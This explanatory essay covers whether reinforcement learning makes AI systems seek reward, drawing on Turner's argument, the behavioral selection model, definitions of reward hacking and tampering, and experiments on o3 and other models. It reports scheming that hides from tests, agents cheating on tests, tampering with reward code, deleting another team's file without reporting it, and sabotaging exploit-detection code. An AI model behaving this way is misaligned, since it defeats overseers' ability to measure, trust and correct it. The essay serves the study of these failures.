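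One objection is that the robot might think early on, "If putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it," and training would strengthen that thought too. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think, "If putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it." Nobody worries that training will produce a robot obsessed with blue walls, so he asks why anyone should single out the thought about reward.

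The reply works well for a robot that does one job in one room. But if the robot moves between rooms, the colour of the walls changes while the connection between success and reward stays the same. Turner himself makes this point, noting that if a system learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks may strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens its own routines only in its own setting. He adds that the same training also selects for doing the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one possible reason for doing them.

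Language models are a harder case because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He had expected a system to acquire aims such as putting trash away before it had any thoughts about reward, much as people love their friends long before they learn about dopamine. He has since withdrawn that argument for pretrained models and now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did before, though he still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce one.

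### Selection and exploration

Another common argument is that training selects for policies that want reward, because it favours policies that score highly and a policy that wants reward should score highly. Turner answers that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment. Policies that seek reward, the goal or red objects will then get the same return in every episode, so selecting on score doesn't favour any of them over the others. The CoinRun agent that ran right instead of towards the coin is a real example.

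Turner uses evolution to argue that selecting for something does not necessarily produce a system that pursues it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it did not produce people whose overriding aim is to pass on genes. He accepts that training could still produce reward optimisers for some other reason. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because they can know about reward, whereas our ancestors did not know about genes and could not have pursued them even if doing so had been advantageous.

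Selection stops being neutral when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, one of which demands a wrong result. A correct program passes nine, and a program written to satisfy the tests passes all ten. If a group of eight answers contains four of each, the mean score is 9.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the test-passing programs get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1, the same as if the correct programs had failed all ten tests. But this favours anything that makes a model pass the bad test, including a desire to pass tests without any interest in reward.

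Unlike evolution, developers also select for high scores deliberately. They compare training methods, networks and data, and keep the combinations that score best. Even if no single training run creates a reward optimiser, this selection may push development towards systems that are better at getting reward. Still, a system may not come to want what its developers want from it, and developers usually care about more than its training score.

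Some people have based the reward-maximiser view on convergence theorems, which specify when an algorithm is certain to find the best policy. Turner discusses *value iteration*, which stores a value for every state and repeatedly updates it using the values of the states that can come next. A large reward in one state gradually raises the values of distant states.

Turner's example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is fifty steps away, then with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it is worth 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 5.2, to someone at home. If staying at home gives a reward of 0.1 per step forever, staying is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The best policy is therefore to set off for the drug. Turner concludes that a learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy could force its owner to become an addict.

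The theorems that guarantee a learner will find the reward-maximizing policy don't apply to real learners, which never complete the search. Value iteration needs a full description of the environment. Without one, an algorithm such as Q-learning has to try every action in every state repeatedly before its guarantee applies. An AI in the real world that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that practical systems won't explore wireheading as the theorems require, so the theorems don't show that these systems will learn it.

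This is a sound objection to the use of the theorems, but a system can discover a route to reward without exploring everything. A planner can work out what a button does without pressing it, and a language model may have read about similar buttons. Developers can also let a model explore a lot by having it attempt the same programming problem thousands of times. Turner agrees that if an AI pressed its button early in training, the update would make it press again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it. This is simple with a physical button but harder when the model needs access to the same computer that runs its tests.

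### A system that protects its aims

Turner has a different reason for thinking that a robot that can foresee the button's effects won't press it. If the robot already wants trash put away, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and the trash would stay on the floor, so it doesn't press the button. The same reasoning applies to almost any aim that the robot would fail to achieve if its aims changed. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead. They come to care about things such as their dogs, and they don't want to become someone who cares only about stimulation.

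The argument requires a robot with much more foresight than the earlier premises did. The robot must have a stable aim, understand how training would change that aim, and act to prevent the change. It must also have become interested in trash before it developed any strong interest in reward, and pretraining has made that order less certain. By the same reasoning, a robot that already wanted reward more than anything else would protect that aim.

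An AI might also take over the reward button to protect an aim other than reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with him led to the essay, as saying that the AI would probably want control of the button to prevent updates it didn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking, but in either case the person would lose control of the button.

People provide the best evidence that training by reward can make reward itself an aim. Turner thinks some people value reward strongly and many value it a little, and he expects AI systems to have a similarly weak, secondary interest in it. In a footnote, he suggests that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, they would meet his definition of a reward optimiser in that one choice. But Turner doubts that pleasure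 is the same as reward prediction error, and the separation of "liking" from dopamine supports his doubt.

### The behavioural selection model

Turner's last premise allows for a system that cares about something other than reward but still tries to score well, because scoring well helps it get what it cares about. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats this case and the reward-maximiser view as examples of one principle, that training strengthens whatever leads to behaviour that gets it strengthened.

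The model begins with *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that affect what it does, such as the trash robot's grabbing routine. A pattern has *influence* to the extent that the AI would act differently without it, and a pattern is selected when it gains influence. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a *motivation* if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result X. In this sense, "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" can be a motivation. They use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network contains a separate part for each motive.

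To predict which patterns will gain influence, they draw a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the sum of its points for passing tests and a score from a reward model, and the agent's actions affect both. The reward determines which patterns gain influence and so shape the AI's behaviour after release, which then affects the world. They then place a motivation on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase the influence of the pattern behind it.

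Suppose the agent wants a high reward number in a log file. If it edits the log without changing the number that the training program uses, the edit does not reinforce its motivation. But if passing the tests is the easiest way to get a high number in the log, the agent gets reward for acting on the same motivation, and training strengthens it. Whether training favours a motivation can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

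Mallen and Shlegeris find that several very different motivations would earn the maximum reward in this example. A *reward-seeker* pursues reward itself, while an *influence-seeker* pursues influence over the AI's later behaviour. A *schemer* has a further goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible over the long term, and scores well in training to gain influence that would help it achieve that goal. A mixture of narrower motives, one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, could also earn the maximum. The motives the developers intended usually earn less, because the grader sometimes rewards something else.

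These motivations can produce the same behaviour in training, so telling them apart requires situations in which they lead to different actions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful.

| What the AI wants | A faulty test that nobody will check | A credible offer of reward for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passes it | Accepts |
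| Influence after release | Passes it | Refuses, to avoid retraining |
| A long-term aim of its own | Passes it | Probably refuses, for the same reason |
| What its developers intended | Leaves it failing | Refuses |

The offer would expose a reward-seeker but not a competent schemer. If developers removed every model that accepted, they might be left with well-behaved models and schemers that hide their aims well. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore don't think reward-seekers remain the fittest after accounting for developers' pre-release checks.

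A footnote separately discusses wireheading, describing a system that cares about patterns of activity in its own network that training has tied to success, much as happiness is tied to success in people. Such a system would usually behave like a reward-seeker, but would choose to enter a machine that gave it those patterns without the success.

How well a behaviour scores in training only partly predicts whether the model will end up with it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the prediction to updating a probability, where the result also depends on the starting point. Suppose a model begins fifty times as likely to do what its developers intend as to think about its grader, and training multiplies the relative odds of thinking about the grader by ten. The intended behaviour is still five times as likely. Current models may also never try some of the tricks that would raise their reward, in which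 case training cannot strengthen them.

Other influences on the starting point conflict with one another. There are far more possible long-term aims than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to spend time working out why a high score serves its aim, which favours reward-seekers, and following a rule of thumb is quicker than either. A schemer that only ever needs to score well might also lose its other aim through disuse and end up wanting reward itself. Nobody has measured how much each of these influences matters, so the model is more useful for setting out the possibilities than for judging which is most likely.

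The order of events in training may also matter. An AI that is caught and penalised early for one trick may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph, which represents a single episode, is of little use if such histories largely determine the outcome. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), lists the effects of reflection and deliberation as the most important omission. Turner's robot relied on this kind of reasoning when it considered the button and decided to leave it alone.

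### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A mixture of narrow motives can get the maximum reward only if training has produced a motive for every kind of task. On a new kind of task, an AI that tries to work out what the grader will reward may do better immediately, and training will then strengthen that habit. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with language models, which memorise particular texts but also learn general patterns, because a general pattern helps with many texts. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one motive for each may be enough.

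*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In the model, each of the AI's attempts at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own average score. Reasoning about reward can win in a single environment if it starts with a higher average score or if its score improves faster with practice.

The policy with two actions from earlier shows how the race works. If p is the probability of reasoning about reward, the average push towards it is proportional to

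p × (1 − p) × (average score with it − average score without it)

Suppose the habit scores 0.7 and the ordinary approach scores 0.5. When the habit has a probability of 1 per cent, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. At 50 per cent it is 0.05, about 25 times as strong. A rare habit therefore spreads slowly at first, and the ordinary approach's score has time to rise. Once both score 0.7, the push is zero and the habit stops spreading.

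Training in more environments can help reasoning about reward win out over ordinary skills if practice in one environment helps in the others. In *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward is then reinforced in many environments at once and can become dominant even from a very low starting probability. The lower that probability, the more environments are needed, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments that differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same overall result, provided that reasoning about reward raised scores on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills did.

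Much of the argument depends on these provisos. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way never helps an AI that is reasoning about reward, an assumption the post calls unrealistic. One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in every environment, training may do better to improve only that skill. The post presents the effect of variety as a hypothesis and suggests testing it on small language models, where researchers could measure or set the starting scores and the amount of transfer.

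In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It offers a more general theory of why some traits, such as a habit of reasoning about reward, become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, describes the training pressures on a trait as quantities that researchers can measure. They aim to replace qualitative arguments like those between Turner and his critics with something researchers can compare and test, and they checked the framework on several models and training set-ups.

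The variety of training environments is worth measuring because it could favour general strategies, such as seeking reward, even when the total amount of training is fixed. Suppose developers run 1,000 updates. If all of them take place in one environment, a rule that works only there and a general strategy each get 1,000 updates' worth of practice. If the updates are divided equally among 100 environments, each local rule gets only 10. Suppose a tenth of what the general strategy gains in any environment carries over to each of the others. In each environment, it then gets 10 updates' worth of practice directly and 99 from the other environments, for a total of 109. Both get less practice than they would in a single environment, but the general strategy now gets almost eleven times as much as each local rule.

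This argument answers Turner's blue wall better than the selection argument did, because it explains what could set reward apart from other things that accompany success. But it also applies to habits other than reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't a form of reward-seeking, also carries over between tasks. So does following instructions carefully, which a good grader rewards in every task. Which of these habits gains most from varied tasks depends on how often an AI would score higher by thinking about the grader than by doing what the user asked.

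## Reward hacking, reward tampering and reward-seeking told apart

Language models sometimes pass a programming test without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs straight into the code. Most researchers call this "reward hacking", and people have asked Turner whether this behaviour proves that trained systems want reward after all. The question is harder to answer because the phrase has more than one meaning. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) used it for two different behaviours.

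Turner distinguishes two behaviors. One is finding an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding test answers, which a system can do without any idea of reward. The other is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. A system might do this by rewriting its reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store, or by searching for the exact input that gets the highest possible score from its reward model.

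*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues, defines reward hacking mathematically, without referring to the system's reasoning. The definition compares the reward function used in training, called the *proxy*, with a true reward function that measures what the designers want. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1 point, but the proxy counts only the kitchen. A policy that cleans the other two rooms gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. A policy that cleans only the kitchen gets 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable, even though it never rewards anything bad. The paper shows that leaving terms out of a reward function, as here, usually makes it hackable.

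Engineers tend to use "reward hacking" for a symptom. Verma sends readers to the chapters on reward hacking when the training reward goes up but the score on a separate evaluation goes down. The US standards agency NIST also treats reward hacking as a training problem, and uses the term "task loopholes" when discussing evaluations. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses "reward hacking" much more broadly. He includes a network that was trained on labelled examples, without a reward function, and learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising scans from hospitals with many cases.

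The website Reward Hacking in the Wild shows how loosely people now use the term. It collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, but its own classifier labels only 217 of them, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. The most common label is "overeagerness".

### Five narrower terms

Researchers have more precise words for most of these behaviours.

| Term | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
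|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The system scores well by a route its designers didn't intend | Why it took that route |
| Reward tampering | The system changes the mechanism that produces or records the reward signal | Whether it wanted reward |
| Reward-seeking | The system's beliefs about what its grader rewards affect what it does | Whether it behaves badly, and whether reward is an end or a means |
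| Reward optimiser | The system reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward | Whether it has any internal representation of reward |
| Metagaming | The system reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story | What it does as a result |

The definition of reward-seeking comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They use "grader" broadly enough to include a program that monitors a model after release.

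"Metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya applied the term to language models in a March 2026 post for OpenAI. A model can metagame without knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guess about how someone will grade it can be wrong. The term is therefore broader than "evaluation awareness", which is about whether a model has recognised a test.

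Few of these terms imply one another. Tampering that raises the score is also specification gaming, since the designers didn't intend the score to be raised that way. But the coding agent that edited a log file tampered with a record and gained nothing, because the edit didn't change the number used in training. A robot that took control of its reward button to protect its interest in trash would also be tampering, even though it wouldn't want reward.

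A reward optimiser will game a specification whenever it has to choose between the reward and the task, but a reward-seeker might not. A schemer, for example, seeks a high score only while the score helps it towards some other aim. In principle, a system could also be a reward optimiser without being a reward-seeker, because *Reward is not the optimization target* allows for optimisers that contain no representation of reward, while Højmark and colleagues require a reward-seeker to have beliefs about a grader. However, it is hard to see how a system without such beliefs could reliably choose reward in unfamiliar situations.

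Metagaming and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model may work out what its grader rewards and then ignore it or deliberately do the opposite. If the scenario includes information about the grader, the model can act on that information without reasoning about anything outside the scenario.

### Three test cases

Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds a marker to difficult tests that makes the testing program skip them. Training could produce this habit without the model thinking about a grader. Such a model is gaming its specification, but it is neither reward-seeking nor metagaming.

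Editing a test file is also reward tampering if the training program uses that file to grade the model, because the model has then changed its own grader. A model can do this out of simple habit, without any concept of reward, so tampering alone doesn't show that a system wants reward.

The opposite case is a model that thinks about its grader and behaves well. In one of OpenAI's tests, a version of its o3 model had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone inspecting the conversation would see it, and concluded that it had better obey. This reasoning is metagaming, and it is also reward-seeking if the model obeyed because it might be inspected. The model would behave like one that simply follows instructions unless it believed that nobody was checking.

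OpenAI's records show that metagaming can increase without a rise in successful reward hacking. During part of o3's training, before any safety training, the model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight in tests of both its abilities and its alignment. Over the same period, the observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the change, because metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

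Later training, including alignment training, reduced metagaming much more on one test than on another. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of samples. On a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the second test began to act well for better reasons or just stopped writing down its metagaming. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns.

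The third case is a model that writes, "To get higher reward, I should do X." Turner points out four possible explanations:

- The model uses "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It has read many texts in which AI systems talk about reward, and is repeating the pattern.
- It wants reward because reward helps it achieve something else.
- It values reward itself.

Turner argued against only the last of these in 2022. The chains of thought that OpenAI published give some support to the first. In a test where the model filled in a survey about its own future powers, it wrote about how to "maximize final reward", but used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

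The third and fourth explanations both count as reward-seeking, and the first might too, if doing well means pleasing the grader. A sentence like this is therefore reasonable evidence of reward-seeking but poor evidence of a reward optimiser. Researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match, as Højmark and colleagues did. That method can't show whether the model wants reward as a means or as an end.

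### Mistakes the wording has caused

The ambiguity nearly misled Turner himself. By 2025, language models were gaming their specifications so often that he drafted a post conceding that some of his 2022 predictions had been wrong. He then realised that those predictions were about systems that mainly value the reward signal, so hard-coded test answers had no bearing on them. He thinks he would never have been tempted to retract anything if everyone had simply said that models game specifications a lot.

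Turner's own definition helps explain the confusion, because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. In the earlier example of the program with ten tests, one of which demands a wrong result, a model that always satisfies the faulty test has chosen reward over the task. If it did so reliably in every kind of work, it would meet the wording of the definition without caring about the reward signal. So people had some grounds for thinking that widespread gaming counted against Turner.

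Turner has since said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish evidence of a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions or examples that taught the system to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. This last condition is narrower than the 2022 definition and can be hard to apply. One reader raised the case of a model that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This interfered with a measurement, but the model may have treated it as just another way to get a low time.

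A mistake in the other direction is to conclude that reinforcement learning must produce reward maximisers because textbooks define it as maximising reward. Turner attributes this reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio. A trained network may pursue something other than reward, as the CoinRun agent did. Turner's objection would stand even if experiments found a reward optimiser, because the evidence would come from the experiments rather than the definition.

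Current teaching material still conflates the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that "The policy optimizes the reward actually implemented", whatever its designer intended. It gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. But the training algorithm did the optimising. It gave the model a habit of writing at length, and the model may not be optimising anything as it writes.

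The distinction matters for predicting what the model will do after training. A model that writes long answers out of habit will keep writing them for everyone, but one that writes them to get a high grade might stop once it concludes that no grader is reading. The distinction hardly matters to an engineer fixing the reward model, and the book's advice to record real performance separately from the training reward is sound either way.

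### Whether to change the vocabulary

The main replacement term for the behaviour is "specification gaming", which Turner prefers and which doesn't mention reward. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead uses "cheating", which it defines as a model improving its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. The word is easy to understand, but in ordinary speech it implies that the cheat knows the rules, and the model that skips tests out of habit may not know them.

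Replacing the word "reward" as the name for the number is harder. Turner's "cognition-updater" hasn't caught on. "Reinforcement" has a long history, but using it would blur Sutton and Barto's distinction between the reward signal and the reinforcement signal. A reader of Turner's 2022 essay suggested a smaller change, which is to keep "reward" and specify whose target one means. The algorithm has an optimisation target and the trained policy may have a different one, so "the agent's target" is ambiguous.

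There are good reasons to keep the term "reward". Decades of textbooks and papers use it, and it correctly names what the algorithm is designed to increase. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* adds that the people who build these systems are trying to produce something that maximises a reward function, within certain constraints. They will keep changing the training until the score goes up, even if no network ever pursues reward.

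Some critics go further and say that the word describes language models accurately. One argued on LessWrong that Turner's claim applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that language models, like people, do optimise reward, which is why they hack it. Another reader asked for a theorem or a paper in support. In an earlier answer to the question, the critic had said more cautiously that a model-free algorithm may produce something that optimises reward, and that a model-based one may produce something that doesn't. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't support the stronger claim about language models.

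On balance, calling a number in a training program "reward" does little harm, but the term "reward hacking" does more because it suggests a motive that we usually can't infer from the observed behaviour.

### How often the newest models do it

The latest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. Gray Swan says its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists 20 models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for several that are not among the newest entries.

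| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

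The test also covers more than specification gaming. According to Faisal, it counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. That is bad behaviour, but it looks more like carelessness than an attempt to get a high score. A low result suggests that a model behaves well in these scenarios, though it can't show that the model isn't a reward-seeker, since a reward-seeker that suspected a test would behave well too.

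Other evaluations give different results because they use different tasks and definitions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, found reward hacking rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent among 13 models, counting skipped checks and tampering together. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. OpenAI's newer models do very well on Gray Swan's test, but METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much OpenAI's models have improved.

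Rogero's review of the evidence found that more capable models game their tasks in more sophisticated ways, but studies conflict on whether they do it more often. Models that behave well on standard tasks may also start gaming harder ones.

The rate of reward hacking can also vary widely within the same models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

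Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a new problem with no submissions to copy: 70 per cent did so, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid calls all of this reward hacking, but the experiments changed only what the agents had read. No training program was scoring their answers and adjusting their weights, so there was no reward in the technical sense.

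## What experiments show about what rewarded systems learn

Vaid's agents cheated more because of what they had just read, so researchers can't tell what a system learned in training by counting how often it cheats. They learn more by comparing the system at different stages of training, or by finding a situation where two rules it might have learned would lead to different behaviour.

In the CoinRun experiment, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, the agent kept running right, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before and often passing the coin. It had learned how to get through a level but not to seek the coin, as the designers intended. The usual remedy is to include some training levels where the coin is elsewhere, so that running right earns less reward than going for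 the coin.

Varying the tasks may not correct a model that has learned to please its grader, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on every task, so its scores won't reveal anything for training to correct.

The CoinRun agent had no concept of reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a language model that had one. They trained it on a series of tasks it could game. In the first ones, it could score well by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit what appeared to be the code that calculated its reward. By Turner's count, it changed the code in 8 of about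 33,000 trials. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

The training had made tampering possible but very rare. Editing the code was easy, so a model that wanted reward above all should have done it nearly every time. The rarity of tampering is therefore good evidence that this model was not a reward optimiser. It is weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning and know much more about how developers train them.

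### The same reward can teach different things

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 study that Turner co-wrote, found a case in which a model learned to cheat from training only on honest answers, so better graders would not have prevented it. The researchers instructed a model to exploit the tests in programming problems, collected its answers, and threw away every answer that did so. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on the remaining answers. Afterwards, the model exploited tests more often than it had before the training.

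The researchers' explanation is that the honest answers included reasoning about the tests and how to get round them. Training strengthened that reasoning along with the correct code, much as REINFORCE strengthens everything in a high-scoring answer. The set-up was artificial because the instruction to cheat had prompted this reasoning. But a model in ordinary training may also consider cheating and then solve the problem properly, and a grader that checks only the final program can't distinguish that answer from one that never mentioned cheating.

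In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the statement "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without the statement. They suggest that the request makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

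That difference can be large. Suppose a model exploits tests 5 per cent of the time when not asked to and 90 per cent of the time when asked, and training raises both rates to 99 per cent. The odds of exploiting (the chance of doing it divided by the chance of not doing it) rise from about 0.05 to 99 without the request, an increase of nearly 1,900 times, but only from 9 to 99 with it, an increase of 11 times. The second increase is smaller because the model already tended to follow instructions.

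*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers first made sure that a model knew about several exploits, for example by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable. One exploit ended the testing program early with a signal that every test had passed.

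After the model learned to exploit the tests, it also began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such exploits, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. In other training runs, the prompt told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still learned to exploit them more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other misbehaviour was 75 to 90 per cent lower.

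The grader had rewarded both models for the same exploits, but one model's instructions implied that the exploits broke the rules, while the other's allowed them. The experiments with random scores had shown that the effect of a reward depends on a model's habits. Here it also depended on the instructions the model had when it earned the reward.

Anthropic's result doesn't seem to be limited to its own models or training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes similar experiments on open models, which also produced misalignment, though not uniformly. One of the most misaligned was an Olmo model with 7 billion weights. Misalignment was greater in runs where the model reasoned about the exploit, which fits the finding about honest answers with dishonest reasoning.

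Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies, including inoculation, can hide misalignment instead of removing it, so that something in the prompt can trigger it again. If the model has learned "exploit tests when the instructions allow it", its behavior depends largely on what it treats as permission.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker is a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and none of these experiments measured whether a model does this. Researchers could read the model's reasoning, but a model may act on such a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't lead clearly to what it does. They could also state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but Højmark and colleagues found that models often recognise this as a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5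 saw a conflict between a grader and a user, concluded that someone was testing it, and wrote the code the way the user wanted. A thorough reward-seeker would do the same if it thought the real grader wanted it to side with users.

They therefore used a training method called *synthetic document finetuning* to change the beliefs. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for instance, OpenAI's graders prefer one style of code. Another language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. According to one, a script for a training video, programs written in the favoured style passed 96 per cent of quality checks. They then trained the model to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining. The documents described only the graders' preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them, because the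 model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

The first version of the experiment failed. The researchers trained each test model to please one particular party, then taught it a single party's preference at a time. Each model changed its code by about the same amount whichever party's preference it was taught. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Belief transfer would make an ordinary helpful model look like a reward-seeker, since users may well want whatever a grader rewards.

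So they set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature f and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The *grader gap* is then

(rate of f when the grader wants f and the users don't) − (rate of f when the users want f and the grader doesn't)

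If a model always does what the grader wants, the rates are 100 and 0 per cent, a gap of 100 points. If it always does what the users want, the gap is −100 points. A model that ignores both and uses the feature 60 per cent of the time in each copy has a gap of zero.

The features were matters of taste in Python programming. They were whether to build a list with a *comprehension* (a compact one-line expression) or a loop that adds items one at a time, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should try to recover from errors or stop at once. Besides the grader and the users, the parties were OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because there was no special reason to expect a model to follow it.

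To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python problems, every model favoured the party it had been trained to please. The model trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training hadn't fully overcome the habits of the original model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which already favoured the grader. Training had still moved it towards users compared with the original.

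This check shows that the method can distinguish models with different loyalties. It is less certain that the method would detect a loyalty that formed gradually over a long training run, because the researchers gave these models their preferences through a small number of examples. A gap near zero on a new model is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the training on the documents didn't work, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

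### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or saved snapshots of the model, from one long run of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities, and none of the checkpoints had received safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, two for every combination of three features and six pairs of parties, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. In ten of the sets, the model also faced a moral choice, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only its coding style for this measurement.

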